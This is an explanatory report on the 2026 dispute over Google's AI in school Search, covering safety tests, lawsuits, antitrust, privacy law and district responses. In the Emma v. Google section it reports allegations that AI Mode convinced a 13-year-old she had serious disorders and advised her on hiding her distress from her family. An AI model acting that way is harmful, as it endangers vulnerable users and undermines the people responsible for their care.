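Search failed all five. For the mental health part, testers wrote 652 prompts about 13 conditions. For each feature, they judged that 214 prompts clearly called for a crisis hotline or a referral to medical help, and they counted how often the AI gave one. They set the passing mark at 95% because human crisis counselors also miss some cases.

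| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews gave a hotline or referral | AI Mode gave a hotline or referral |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for one | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

AI Mode did better than AI Overviews on every subject and passed on suicidal thoughts, a category Search failed because of AI Overviews. Common Sense Media thinks AI Mode did better partly because it considers what the user wrote earlier, and concludes that Google already has safer technology it could use. That seems right, and it is a more useful criticism than the headline rating because Google could act on it without removing AI from Search.

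Researchers wrote the prompts to find weaknesses, so a 58% referral rate does not mean that 42% of distressed children get no help from Google. Sometimes the AI gave no response and the tester saw only links, which can be the right choice if the links are good. In one such case, though, the links included forums where people discussed suicidal thoughts. The testers also credited both features with making clear that they were AI and pointing lonely users toward other people, based on about 500 prompts about loneliness, romantic attachment and similar subjects.

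Schools cannot avoid the problem by choosing the Gemini app instead, but they can at least turn that chatbot off. The school version missed signs of psychosis and mania when the same organization tested it in January, and it sometimes described symptoms as strengths, such as a "superpower", according to Torney.

Google told Common Sense Media before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the nonprofit did not check them. Google has also written that it trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. These are the right things to work on, but schools lack a new round of independent tests, on real school accounts, to show whether the changes worked.

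### Emma v. Google

The protest organizers relied less on these tests than on the lawsuit alleging that AI Mode had encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a seventh grader, called Emma in the court papers. By the time of the protests, Google had not answered the allegations in detail, and no court had ruled on them.

Sources disagree on the date of the lawsuit. The Chicago organizers gave it as November 5, and the family's lawyers date it November 4 in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). An AFP story, The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), and the New York Times report in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) both put the filing on Monday, which was November 2. The lawyers filed the case in Santa Clara County Superior Court, a California state court. It moved to federal court on Wednesday,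 November 4, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Most likely, the family sued on November 2 and the lawyers announced the case two days later.

Emma was a 13-year-old in Charlotte, North Carolina, with good grades and no history of mental illness, according to her parents. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT. Her lawyers say that AI Mode appeared one day when she used Google Search, and that she had never gone looking for a chatbot. They allege that she began using it heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. According to the complaint, it convinced her that she had several serious disorders and advised her on hiding her distress from her family.

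Her parents learned of this in mid-March, after monitoring software from another company flagged one of her documents. EdTech Law Center says the software was still sending its warnings to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier, and the alert reached the parents through her. They took their daughter for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now sees a therapist every week. Google's lawyers may well blame the school for this lapse in its alerts, and the family would presumably reply that Google never alerted anyone.

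The family makes these legal claims:

1. Google designed the product defectively and failed to warn people about its dangers.
2. Google was negligent.
3. It fraudulently concealed the risks. The lawyers allege that top executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was dangerous and released it anyway to catch up with competitors.
4. It inflicted emotional distress.
5. It broke California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026.

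The fraud claim will probably be among the hardest to prove, since the family needs evidence of what executives knew. Google can respond to the chatbot law claim by arguing that AI Mode is a search tool and not a companion. The family can answer that a child who sends thousands of messages a month is not using it to search. Their lawyers argue more broadly that Google exploited its trusted position in schools by "sneaking" Gemini into Chromebooks (quoted in Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*).

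Google also has a defense that has helped it in a similar case: Section 230, the law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. In July, a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a lawsuit that accused the company of designing school Chromebooks and software that exposed children to harmful content, because Section 230 seemed to bar the claims (Dinzeo, 2026, *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools*). Emma's lawyers have a stronger position on this point because Google's own AI wrote the replies she read. They still have to prove that those replies caused her crisis, which is difficult when a teenager's troubles may have several causes.

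Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around those safeguards. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, told AFP that Emma was still able to keep going back and that the safeguards were "obviously insufficient".

AI Mode gave a hotline or referral for 96% of the prompts about suicidal thoughts, but that result doesn't contradict this lawsuit. The testers worked months after Emma's conversations, so Google may have improved the product by then. The family's complaint is about what happens when a child ignores the offer of help and keeps talking for weeks. The testers counted only whether the AI made the offer, so a chatbot could pass every time and still be bad for such a child.

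One lawsuit cannot show how common such cases are, even if every allegation is true. But if the account is accurate, it illustrates the protesters' complaint about controls better than any test could, because Emma's school blocked the chatbots, as a cautious school was supposed to, and she still found one in the search engine. Liddell wants schools to keep Search off until Google removes AI Mode or ensures that every student is always safe with it. No company could promise the second, so in practice he is asking for Search without AI Mode. EdTech Law Center has since joined a class action by parents over Google's AI in schools, announced in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

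### The Brookings report

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), a report by researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concluded that at present the "risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". IFPS cited the report to support its three-year moratorium, and Eng also quotes this passage.

They consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries, reviewed more than 400 studies and convened a panel of experts. They called the project a "premortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why before they carry it out. This is a good way to find dangers early, and it makes sense for a technology that reached schools before anyone had tested it there, but it is designed to look for risks. The conclusion is an informed judgment about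 a large body of opinion and research of uneven quality. Nobody has measured the harms and benefits of AI in schools on a single scale.

The researchers also accept that AI has benefits. It can adjust a text to a student's reading level, which helps children who are learning a new language, and make schoolwork more accessible to students with disabilities. It can reach children who have no school to go to, such as girls in Afghanistan. It can also save teachers time on planning and paperwork. Most of these uses involve a teacher or a purpose-built program, and a district could keep them while removing AI from its students' search results. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, a separate Brookings article (Burns, 2026), discusses how AI tutors should work alongside human ones, as LearnLM did in Britain.

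The report therefore supports the protesters' caution more than it supports any particular moratorium, and IFPS itself chose the three-year length. The report's conclusion is about AI as children use it now, and better products could change that conclusion.

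## The protesters' case on market power, data and control of schools

Better AI could address most of the complaints about learning and safety, but it would not satisfy protesters who object to Google's power over schools or to the company profiting from children.

### Khan's charge of coercion

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the best-known version of the complaint about power. "Google is using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI," she wrote on X on November 3, in a post that Eng quotes. She was responding to the policy as newspapers first reported it.

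The closest legal idea is tying, in which a company supplies one product only to customers who also take another. Tying is often legal, but it can break antitrust law if the company has enough power over the first product to force the second on its customers, and if competitors lose a substantial amount of business as a result. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who discusses the school dispute in *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?* (2026), gives the example of a salt producer that required canneries using its salt machines to buy its salt as well. The canneries needed salt anyway, and other producers lost the chance to sell it to them.

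The policy newspapers first reported would have fit this description fairly well. The Gemini app is a separate product from Search, and Microsoft offers schools a rival chatbot, so a district that used Microsoft's could have complained that Google was making it take Gemini to keep Search. Google's clarification removed that condition and left only the AI inside Search, and a case against that is much harder to bring.

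Schools pay nothing for Search, which makes a tying claim harder to make but probably doesn't defeat it. The Clayton Act, which bans tying most explicitly, covers only sales and leases of goods, so a school would need to rely on the broader Sherman Act. Courts have applied that law to free products. Microsoft charged nothing extra for the browser it bundled with Windows in the 1990s, and a federal judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, which is free to users. A school would still struggle to show what it had lost, because it paid nothing for the AI.

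Google has a better argument that AI Overviews are part of Search rather than a separate product. Courts test this mainly by asking whether enough customers want the two separately. The protests are some evidence that they do, and Google already offers plain links through its Web filter. AI Mode looks even more like a separate product because it does much the same job as the Gemini app. But judges are reluctant to redesign products. In 2001, an appeals court refused to treat Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows as automatically illegal and said the benefits had to be weighed against the harm to competition.

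Schools can also use another search engine, as Chicago has said it might, so "coerce" is a rather strong word. The option to switch doesn't settle the legal question, because the judge found that Google had a monopoly even though people could always switch to Bing. Google's power over schools depends on how hard it is for them to leave. A district would need to do some checking before it changed search engines, but its laptops, files and assignments would stay as they were.

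Even if a school overcame these obstacles, it would still face Hovenkamp's main objection. Tying law protects competition between sellers, and schools that want no AI in Search are not trying to get AI from another seller. Hovenkamp compares them to a customer who wants the bakery to leave the nuts off her brownies. She wasn't going to buy nuts elsewhere, so no other seller loses a sale. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *Jefferson Parish Hospital*, a 1984 tying case.

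He is right about most of the protesters, who wanted less AI, not another company's AI. He allows that a school might have a claim if it wanted to use another company's AI with Google's search. A competitor might also argue that children who see Gemini's answers in every search will choose Gemini as adults, and that rivals will lose customers as a result. The competitor would have to prove this, and Google's policy lets schools use as many rival chatbots as they like. Khan described Google's bargaining power well, but a tying lawsuit over AI Overviews would probably fail. Hovenkamp points out that other laws, such as tort law, deal with harm to individuals. Emma's family is relying on those laws in its lawsuit over AI Mode.

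### What the search monopoly ruling covers

A court ruling supports Khan's phrase "search monopoly". The Justice Department and 11 state attorneys general sued Google in 2020, and after a 10-week trial Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that "Google is a monopolist", according to Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*.

The ruling was about how Google kept its monopoly. ProMarket's *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search* (2025) explains that Google had signed contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine in several browsers, on Android phones and with cellular companies. Those contracts have nothing to do with school accounts or with AI on the results page. Having a monopoly is also legal in itself, so a school could not win on the ruling alone and would still have to show that Google had done something new and illegal.

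The remedies Mehta ordered in 2025 are more relevant to the dispute. Google may no longer use its Play Store or Maps to make phone makers preinstall the Gemini app, according to The Sling, a website on competition policy. The worry behind that rule is much like Khan's, that Google will use a product everyone needs to spread its AI. But the rule does not protect schools.

Google must also license search data and results to would-be rivals. In principle, a rival could use Google's results to build an AI-free search engine for schools. But it would need a way to make money, since children don't pay for search and it shouldn't track them for advertisers, so schools can't count on this happening soon.

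A second federal judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that neither judge broke up the company.

In 2026, Mehta dismissed three antitrust suits over AI in Search from publishers and the education company Chegg, which objected that Google used their content without paying and then competed with them through AI answers. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, stresses that Mehta rejected only the theories these companies put forward. She thinks the government is better equipped to bring a new kind of monopoly case. Democrats in Congress asked for a federal investigation of the schools policy on December 1, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026). The FTC, one of the two agencies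 they approached, can challenge "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute, which reaches somewhat further than tying law. But it would still need to show harm to competition, and the protesters mostly complain of harm to children.

### The "pipeline of future users"

The protesters also suspect that Google gives schools cheap or free products to win customers. In *Tell Google*, the New York organizers cited an NBC News report of January 23, 2026, on internal documents about creating a "pipeline of future users".

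The documents came from a federal court in California, where Google was among the companies facing lawsuits over social media's effects on young people. Starry Hope's *Google Sees Chromebooks in Schools as a 'Pipeline of Future Users'* reports that one slide used that phrase for Google's growing presence in schools through Chromebooks, Workspace and YouTube. Starry Hope recommends Chromebooks and has a financial interest in their sale, so it had little reason to make the slides sound worse than they were. A November 2020 presentation was more explicit about putting children in front of Google's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said that the documents "mischaracterized our work", Rogelberg reports. The slides were Google's own, which weakens that objection, although an employee's pitch to colleagues is not always company policy.

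The presentation dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when Google had no chatbot to give students. It is good evidence of why Google wanted to be in classrooms, but not of why it refused to offer AI-free Search six years later. The refusal even fits the "pipeline" rather badly, because if Google cared most about children's loyalty, it would presumably want them on Google Search with or without AI. Instead, it is prepared to lose students whose schools reject Search with AI, though it may expect very few schools to do so.

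A more mundane explanation is that Google builds its main products for everyone, and schools are a small part of the audience. This creates a problem for both Search and YouTube. Justin Reich of MIT told NBC News that YouTube is caught between tailoring itself to schools and appealing to the whole world (Daniel, 2026, *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'*).

Other companies also want students as customers. A New York Times summary in MATR's *A.I. Companies are trying to capture the brains of American's students* (2026) describes how Apple, Google and Microsoft have long competed for classrooms. Schools have always bought from companies that hope to profit, and that motive doesn't prove that the product is bad, but it is a good reason for a school board to ask someone other than the seller how much AI children need.

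### What Google promises about student data

The Chicago organizers wrote on their Action Network page, "The price of a public education shouldn't be kids' personal data." Google tells families in its *Guardian's Guide to AI in Education* that schools stay in control of their data.

The company also promises not to train its AI on that data, but its wording varies. In its post on keeping students safe, Google writes that it uses no Workspace for Education data to improve or train AI models. Google's *Advancing education* makes a narrower promise, that the company will not use data from the "Core Services", such as Docs and Classroom, to train the models behind Gemini and Search "without permission". The page doesn't explain who would give that permission.

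Search is outside the core services, so neither version of the promise clearly covers what a student types into AI Mode, the product the protesters worry about most. Google may well treat those conversations as carefully as data from the core services, but parents can't tell that from the promise. Google could fix this by adding a sentence to it.

Google's promise not to personalize ads with students' data is broader, because it applies to the account rather than to particular services. The promise doesn't apply when a student searches without signing in, though Google then knows less about who the student is.

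The guide that contains this promise also says that administrators can turn on services outside the core "with parental consent". If Google applies this to the new Search setting in 2027, districts will need parents' agreement before students can use Search with their school accounts, and a parent could refuse. Many districts will probably include Search on a long form that parents sign at the start of the year.

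### What federal law requires

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools that receive federal education money. It lets parents see their child's education records and ask for corrections. A school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses identifying information from those records.

FERPA has a large exception for companies that do work the school's own staff would otherwise do. A district can give records to Google or to the maker of a reading program without asking parents if the company needs them for a legitimate educational purpose and the district directly controls how the company uses them. The company may not use the records for anything else. Parents cannot sue under FERPA but can complain to the Department of Education. The main penalty is the loss of federal money, which would hurt the school more than the software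 company.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, applies to the companies themselves. If a company's online service is aimed at children under 13, or the company knows that a user is under 13, it must tell parents what data it collects and get their consent before collecting it. The FTC, which enforces the law, has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

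The FTC tightened its COPPA rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rules now count voiceprints as personal information, which is relevant to a program like Amira that listens to young children read. The agency also said that passing a child's data to another company to train AI is not an integral part of a service, so it requires separate consent.

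COPPA doesn't protect students aged 13 and over, who include nearly everyone in high school. Neither law keeps AI out of schools. With the right contract, a district can let a company's AI read a 15-year-old's essays without asking the parents, even if outsiders can't easily check any of the contract's promises.

### AI models inside other school software

The Chicago organizers' most specific claim about data was that dozens of apps approved for the city's schools shared data with Google and other AI companies.

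This can happen without a student opening a chatbot. For example, a student might type a paragraph into a writing program that uses one of OpenAI's models. The program sends the paragraph to OpenAI's computers with instructions to comment on it, then shows the student the reply. The program might send only the paragraph, or it might also send the student's name and earlier work, though a well-designed program would leave out the name.

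The organizers didn't identify the applications on their page, and Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS) was unsure about its own list of products that might contain generative AI. "Sharing" student data could also mean that an AI company processes a student's paragraph and then deletes it, or that it keeps the paragraph and trains its next model on it. If companies follow the contracts that Chicago Public Schools (CPS) says it requires, most of the sharing should be of the first kind.

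The organizers have a stronger case when they complain that parents didn't know about this and had no say in it. Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act already requires districts to publish their agreements with software companies and to show which subcontractors may receive students' data. But if IFPS can't tell which products use AI, an ordinary parent is unlikely to be able to. CPS could address much of this complaint by adding a column to its public database that names the AI model inside each product.

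Chicago parents had some reason for distrust unrelated to AI. The organizers' page links to a February 2026 news report that Chicago Public Schools and PowerSchool, a school software company, had agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle a lawsuit over students' privacy.

### Who should decide

Cassie Creswell of IFPS told Eng that it was "fundamentally problematic that a for-profit company is dictating the terms" of how technology works in schools. The organizers wanted educators, families and school boards to have more say than Google. This argument doesn't depend on AI being bad for children. An elected board that wanted Gemini in every classroom could make the same argument, and parents who disagreed could try to vote the board out.

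Google says it agrees with the principle. "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," Phillips wrote on November 3. Farrell (2026) reports in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* that the company said "schools are in control" in its reply to critics that day.

This is largely true of the Gemini products. When a product is off by default, children get it only if someone in the district decides they should, so a district too busy to discuss AI goes without it. In August, such districts got the Gemini tab if they already allowed the chatbot. The new default is a real concession to people who think schools should choose first.

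Google's answer does not cover Search. If a school board decides that sixth graders should search the web and read the pages themselves, its only choices in the Admin console are to approve the AI answers or take away Google Search. Farrell rightly thought that Google's reply ignored this criticism.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same point three days after the announcement. In *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, Mir (2026) acknowledges that Google had separated Gemini from Search but still calls the result an ultimatum to accept generative AI or "de-google your school". Mir thinks everyone, not just schools, should have "clear set-and-forget controls". Mir exaggerates what happened in August, though this doesn't affect the argument about controls. The article says Google activated Gemini for 150 million K-12 students, but that is roughly Google's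 figure for Classroom users worldwide.

Schools came to rely on Google Search when it gave students links, and Google added the AI afterward. Textbooks, by contrast, stay the same after a school board approves them. This difference weakens a reply Google could make, that customers don't usually get to design what they buy and that nobody calls it an ultimatum when boards choose from the textbooks publishers offer.

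Google could also change the defaults again. It announced in the summer of 2025 that Gemini would be on by default for the new school year but did not follow through, according to Torney. In 2026 it reversed itself on Gemini in Classroom within three months. A district that relies on the November promise has control only as long as Google keeps it. Large districts such as New York and Chicago may have enough influence to get the promise into a contract, with a rule that no new AI feature reaches students without the district's approval. Small districts would probably have to accept Google's standard terms.

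Educators, families and boards often want different things, which complicates the protesters' position. In Los Angeles, parents welcomed a moratorium that the elected board had never voted on. Fairplay's five-year pause would prevent a local board from choosing to try an AI tutor. People who support both the pause and local control have to explain why a board should be free to refuse AI but not to accept it. They can reasonably answer that governments set safety rules for school buses and lunches without asking each board, but that argument is about safety and depends on the evidence of harm.

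### Data centers

The Chicago and New York organizers also objected to the "devastating environmental impact" of the large data centers that run AI, which they blamed for polluting air and water and warming the planet. This is an objection to AI in general, since children's searches are a small part of the data centers' work. It still favors turning off AI answers for school accounts over hiding them with software, because Google would still use a little electricity to generate the hidden answers.

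## What Google, school districts and lawmakers did after the protests

In the three weeks after the protests, Google did not agree to offer schools Search without AI, though it hinted that its plans could change. More than 500 of its workers asked it to give way, Los Angeles removed the AI from Google's results on its students' devices, and parents from eight states sued. Nearly 40 members of Congress asked for federal investigations.

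### Google's answer to the protests

Google said little about the protests. Two days before the rallies, Eng asked the company about them and about AI-free Search, but its representatives answered neither question. After the rallies, a spokesperson said Google was working to improve Search for classrooms and testing Guided Learning, according to TechSpot.

Guided Learning is a reasonable answer to parents who worry about copied homework, but it doesn't satisfy people who want less AI in school, because it is still a chatbot even if it asks better questions. Reese Mackey, a high school junior who was one of about 30 people outside Google's Chicago office, wanted lessons and feedback from teachers rather than from "a bot whose only job is to be a yes man".

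Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, had said at a virtual briefing that if a school simply wants AI off, "they have the choice to not have Search on at all". A Google spokesperson was less firm, telling the education news site EdSurge that the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) quotes both remarks.

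This was the closest Google came in November to conceding on AI-free Search, and it committed the company to nothing. It is also hard to reconcile with what Google has said elsewhere. Associated Press' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that Google has said it is not possible to take AI out of its search products. If Google believes that, schools' feedback could change the timetable or the details of Guided Learning but could not lead to AI-free Search, which the protesters care about most. The news agency may only have been paraphrasing Phillips's earlier, weaker claim that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". Taken literally, the claim that AI can't be removed is wrong, since anyone can get plain links from Google by choosing the Web filter.

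As of December 1, Google had not changed its policy or timetable since the day of the protests. The new controls were still due in early 2027. It is unclear whether Google began piloting Guided Learning in Search in selected schools in late November, as planned.

### Los Angeles removes the AI itself

In November the Los Angeles school district, without waiting for Google, turned off AI Overviews in Google searches on the devices it issues to students, the Associated Press reports. Merod writes that it reportedly used another company's app. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that month that students' devices had been without AI Mode since the start of the school year. Teachers and other staff could still use it.

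Los Angeles students therefore had something close to what the protesters wanted, at least on school devices. The district did this without Google's help and, the news agency said, "quietly". The block shows that a results page without AI Overviews works well enough for a very large district to give it to students. Outside software can hide an AI answer without changing how Google builds its results, so the block doesn't prove that Google could easily remove the AI itself.

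The Associated Press went too far when it called Los Angeles the largest district to "sideline the company", because students there were still searching with Google. Kelanic suggested that this could change. He described Google's plans as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite", and the audience applauded when he said the district did not have to keep using Google's products if the changes conflicted with its priorities.

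On November 13, Kelly Gonez, the board member who chairs the AI committee, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She said the timing was "not coincidental", because it followed the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles.

Gonez may be right that the moratoriums explain why Google acted when it did, since it announced its plan two months after the country's two largest districts restricted students' use of AI. But Common Sense Media's complaint in July and the criticism of Gemini in Classroom in August could explain the timing just as well. Google's refusal to offer Search without AI is also older than the moratoriums. Schools couldn't turn off AI Overviews in 2025 either, and the option Google added in November turns off Search, not just AI Overviews.

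### The employees' petition

On November 19, the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America, a union of workers at Google and its parent company, published a petition called "Let Students Search". It asks Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search without disrupting their access to the rest of Search. The union addressed it to chief executive Sundar Pichai, head of Search Elizabeth Hamon Reid, and Phillips.

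The petition's demand is more precise than those in the protest organizers' announcements. A school that likes AI Overviews could keep them, and the petition does not call for a moratorium.

Young reports that Bloomberg counted more than 540 signatures from employees and contractors, and Carrillo and Schmitz put the number above 550 by November 21. That is a very small share of Google's workforce. The union says Phillips alone oversees 3,800 people, so the signers would make up only about a seventh of his staff even if they all worked for him.

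According to the petition, the policy contradicts Google's mission to make the world's information "universally accessible and useful". Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, said teachers, not "the executives who stand to profit", should decide how and when to use AI with their classes. The union also said that if districts lose confidence in Google and switch to other companies, the people who build its school products could lose their jobs. Rob Rose, an engineer on the education team, said decisions like this one "erode the trust schools place in Google".

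The business argument is probably the most likely to persuade Google's management. Executives have already heard from parents and politicians that the policy is unfair. They have more reason to listen when someone on the education team warns that Google could lose customers over it, although Rose gave no example of a district that had left.

The petition would be stronger if the engineers who signed it had explained how hard it would be to separate AI from Search. Some of them may know, and their answer would help settle whether Google is unable or unwilling to offer Search without AI. The union's published arguments are about Google's mission, schools' trust and jobs. *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* (Washenko, 2026) also reported that the union was concerned about Google bundling its AI tools with Search.

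It is unclear whether Pichai, Reid or Phillips replied to the petition. The only company response Young includes is the spokesperson's comment to EdSurge, which was not addressed to the employees.

### New York, Chicago and Frederick County

New York City had the most awkward decision because its moratorium bars software in which younger students use generative AI. Three days after Google's announcement, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) described the city's schools and Google as in a standoff. Kelly Clancy, whose coalition organized the New York rally, told Gould that this was "a perfect time" for schools to wean themselves off Google.

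Clancy's aim of weaning districts off Google would take years. Chromebooks are in about 80% of American classrooms, according to the Associated Press, and many New York students have had their own since the pandemic. A district can change its search engine without replacing its laptops, but it would still depend on Google.

The city does not seem to have decided what to do about Google Search. On December 1, City Council member Shekar Krishnan announced that he and Speaker Julie Menin had written to Google to "demand accountability" and would hold an oversight hearing. The Council can't redesign Google's results page, but a hearing could still be useful if members ask the city's education officials how they plan to reconcile AI Overviews with the moratorium.

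Krishnan also wrote that Google has "a monopoly on education tools in the classroom", but no court has found that. The 2024 ruling against Google was about general search, and a company can be the largest supplier of school software without having a monopoly in the legal sense.

On the evening of the protest, Chicago Public Schools (CPS) said it would try to suppress AI Overviews and would look at other search engines if it couldn't. It is unclear whether it has done either. On December 2, CBS's Chicago station added a local angle to the Associated Press story about the parents' lawsuit. The CBS News headline begins *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* and goes on to name CPS among the districts that block generative AI. CPS was already blocking chatbots by August, though the headline could be read as announcing a new decision.

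Frederick County's school board had acted before Google's announcement, voting 6 to 1 in October to restrict students' use of AI from pre-kindergarten through 12th grade. Only weeks earlier, it had let older students try Gemini with a teacher's permission. TechSpot reports that board members objected that parents had not been warned and that teachers could not turn the tool off on students' devices. The restrictions do not apply to lessons about AI or to accommodations for students with disabilities.

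The second objection shows how the Admin console can fail teachers. A teacher who lets a class use Gemini on Tuesday but wants it off for an essay on Wednesday has to ask the IT department to turn it off or watch 25 screens.

### What it takes to filter Google or replace it

Districts that want search without AI have to either remove the AI from Google's results or give students another search engine. Neither is technically difficult to start, but both need ongoing attention.

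Filtering is less disruptive. Students keep the search engine they know, and teachers don't have to rewrite lessons that refer to it. Most American districts already run a web filter, because federal law requires one at schools that accept certain internet subsidies. An ordinary filter works on whole pages, though, so a district may need another product to remove part of a page. Companies usually charge for such products by the student or the device. Every dollar charged per student each year would cost Los Angeles about $378,000 for the students its moratorium covers. A district of that size can afford this, though it never asked for the feature it would be paying to remove.

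The larger problem is that even a good filter will miss some AI Overviews. If each of those 378,000 students made five searches a day that would produce an AI Overview, and the software removed 99% of the Overviews, students would still see nearly 19,000 a day. This would be a success for a district that wants children to practice reading sources, since a student who sees one AI answer every few weeks can't rely on them for homework. It would be less acceptable to a district that has promised parents no generative AI at all, or one that mainly worries about a rare but dangerous answer to a child in distress.

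Replacing Google Search avoids that problem. Administrators can choose the default search engine in Chrome on the devices they manage, and from early 2027 they will be able to leave Google Search off. Search engines are generally free, so switching mostly takes staff time. Staff have to check how the new engine handles children's data, whether its filter for explicit results is good enough, and whether the district can lock that filter on. Teachers and librarians then have to change their instructions.

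A district that left Google over AI Overviews could find AI answers in its new search engine too. Microsoft's Bing, the obvious alternative, has also put them in its results. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that promotes itself on privacy, has let users turn its AI answers off, but this helps only if the district can lock the setting, because students can otherwise turn the answers back on. Smaller engines also tend to buy many of their results from larger ones, and the larger engines could change the terms.

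A district also has to block or filter the search engines it did not choose. If it hides AI Overviews on Google but leaves Bing open, students will soon find Bing's AI answers. The same problem arises if it switches to Bing and leaves Google open.

A large district with its own technical staff is probably better off filtering Google first and replacing Google only if the filter proves unreliable, which is roughly what Chicago has said it will do. For a small district, a search engine that lets administrators lock AI answers off would be easier to maintain than a filter that needs constant testing. The Associated Press reports that schools are considering other search providers but does not name a district that has switched.

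### The parents' class action

On Tuesday, December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, seeking to represent other parents in a class action. They are asking the court to order Google to "eliminate" its Gemini technology from its education products, and are not asking for money.

The Texas parents are suing over what they say Google's AI does to students in general. Their suit is separate from *Emma v. Google*, in which one family sued in California over AI Mode's alleged effect on their daughter. EdTech Law Center is involved in both.

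*Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (Mion, 2026) reports the parents' claims that Google essentially forces students to use its chatbot at school and that the technology harms their education. The complaint accuses Google of "irreparably damaging the education and well-being of youth" and of treating them as "another market to corner". The word "irreparably" matters legally because an American court will normally order a company to change its conduct only if money could not make up for the harm. Parents who ask for an order and no damages therefore need to show that money would not be enough.

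They can cite the lower exam scores in the Turkish math trial, but they would need to link similar harm to Google's products in American schools. Google can respond with the good results of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone.

The claim that Google forces AI on students is strongest for AI Overviews, because students get them without asking and no district could switch them off in the Admin console. It is much weaker for the Gemini app, which children have at school only if their district allows it. Google immediately made this argument in a statement to the Associated Press, saying that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms", including the ability to manage access and "set digital curfews", and that it would review the claims. Google did not mention Search, and a digital curfew does not block AI answers during the school day.

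Google also said that it builds tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement". That may be true of Google Classroom, but it is an odd description of AI Overviews, which a Google representative defended in 2025 partly by saying that they brought people back to search more often.

The differences between districts could hurt the parents' case before the court considers the evidence. A judge has to decide whether the parents can bring a class action, and Google will probably argue that a student in Los Angeles, whose district has blocked its AI, has little in common with one whose district uses Gemini every day. The parents can answer that Google gave every district the same Search, with no switch to turn off its AI. That argument is stronger in a case about Search than in one about everything called Gemini.

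The order the parents want is also too broad, because it would take Gemini away from districts whose elected boards chose it. It may be too narrow as well. Google does not count Search as part of its education package, so an order limited to "education products" might leave AI Overviews in place, depending on how the court defined the term. Tech Justice Law, an organization that announced the suit, described its aim as ending "compulsory" AI features in schools. An order ending only compulsory features would be easier to defend, because schools that want AI could keep it. It would also come much closer to what the protesters and Google's employees asked for.

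### Calls for investigation

Members of Congress were writing to Google before the dispute over Search began. On October 28, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut had asked the company to explain its research. Their inquiry came six days before Google announced the new policy, so they were not responding to it, but it shows that concern about Google's AI in schools crossed party lines.

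Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pichai on November 9. According to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*, he said Google was putting schools in an "impossible position" by blocking students from Search unless they also had its AI tools. This was accurate for the AI inside Search, but schools could already refuse the Gemini chatbot and keep Search.

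The largest effort came on December 1, the day of the parents' lawsuit. Three House Democrats, Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking two federal agencies to investigate, as Charles (2026) reported in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*. They made a different request of each:

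- They asked the Justice Department whether Google "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products" and to protect that monopoly from competitors.
- They asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look into the effect of large technology companies on students, including any "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and any violations of data privacy protections.

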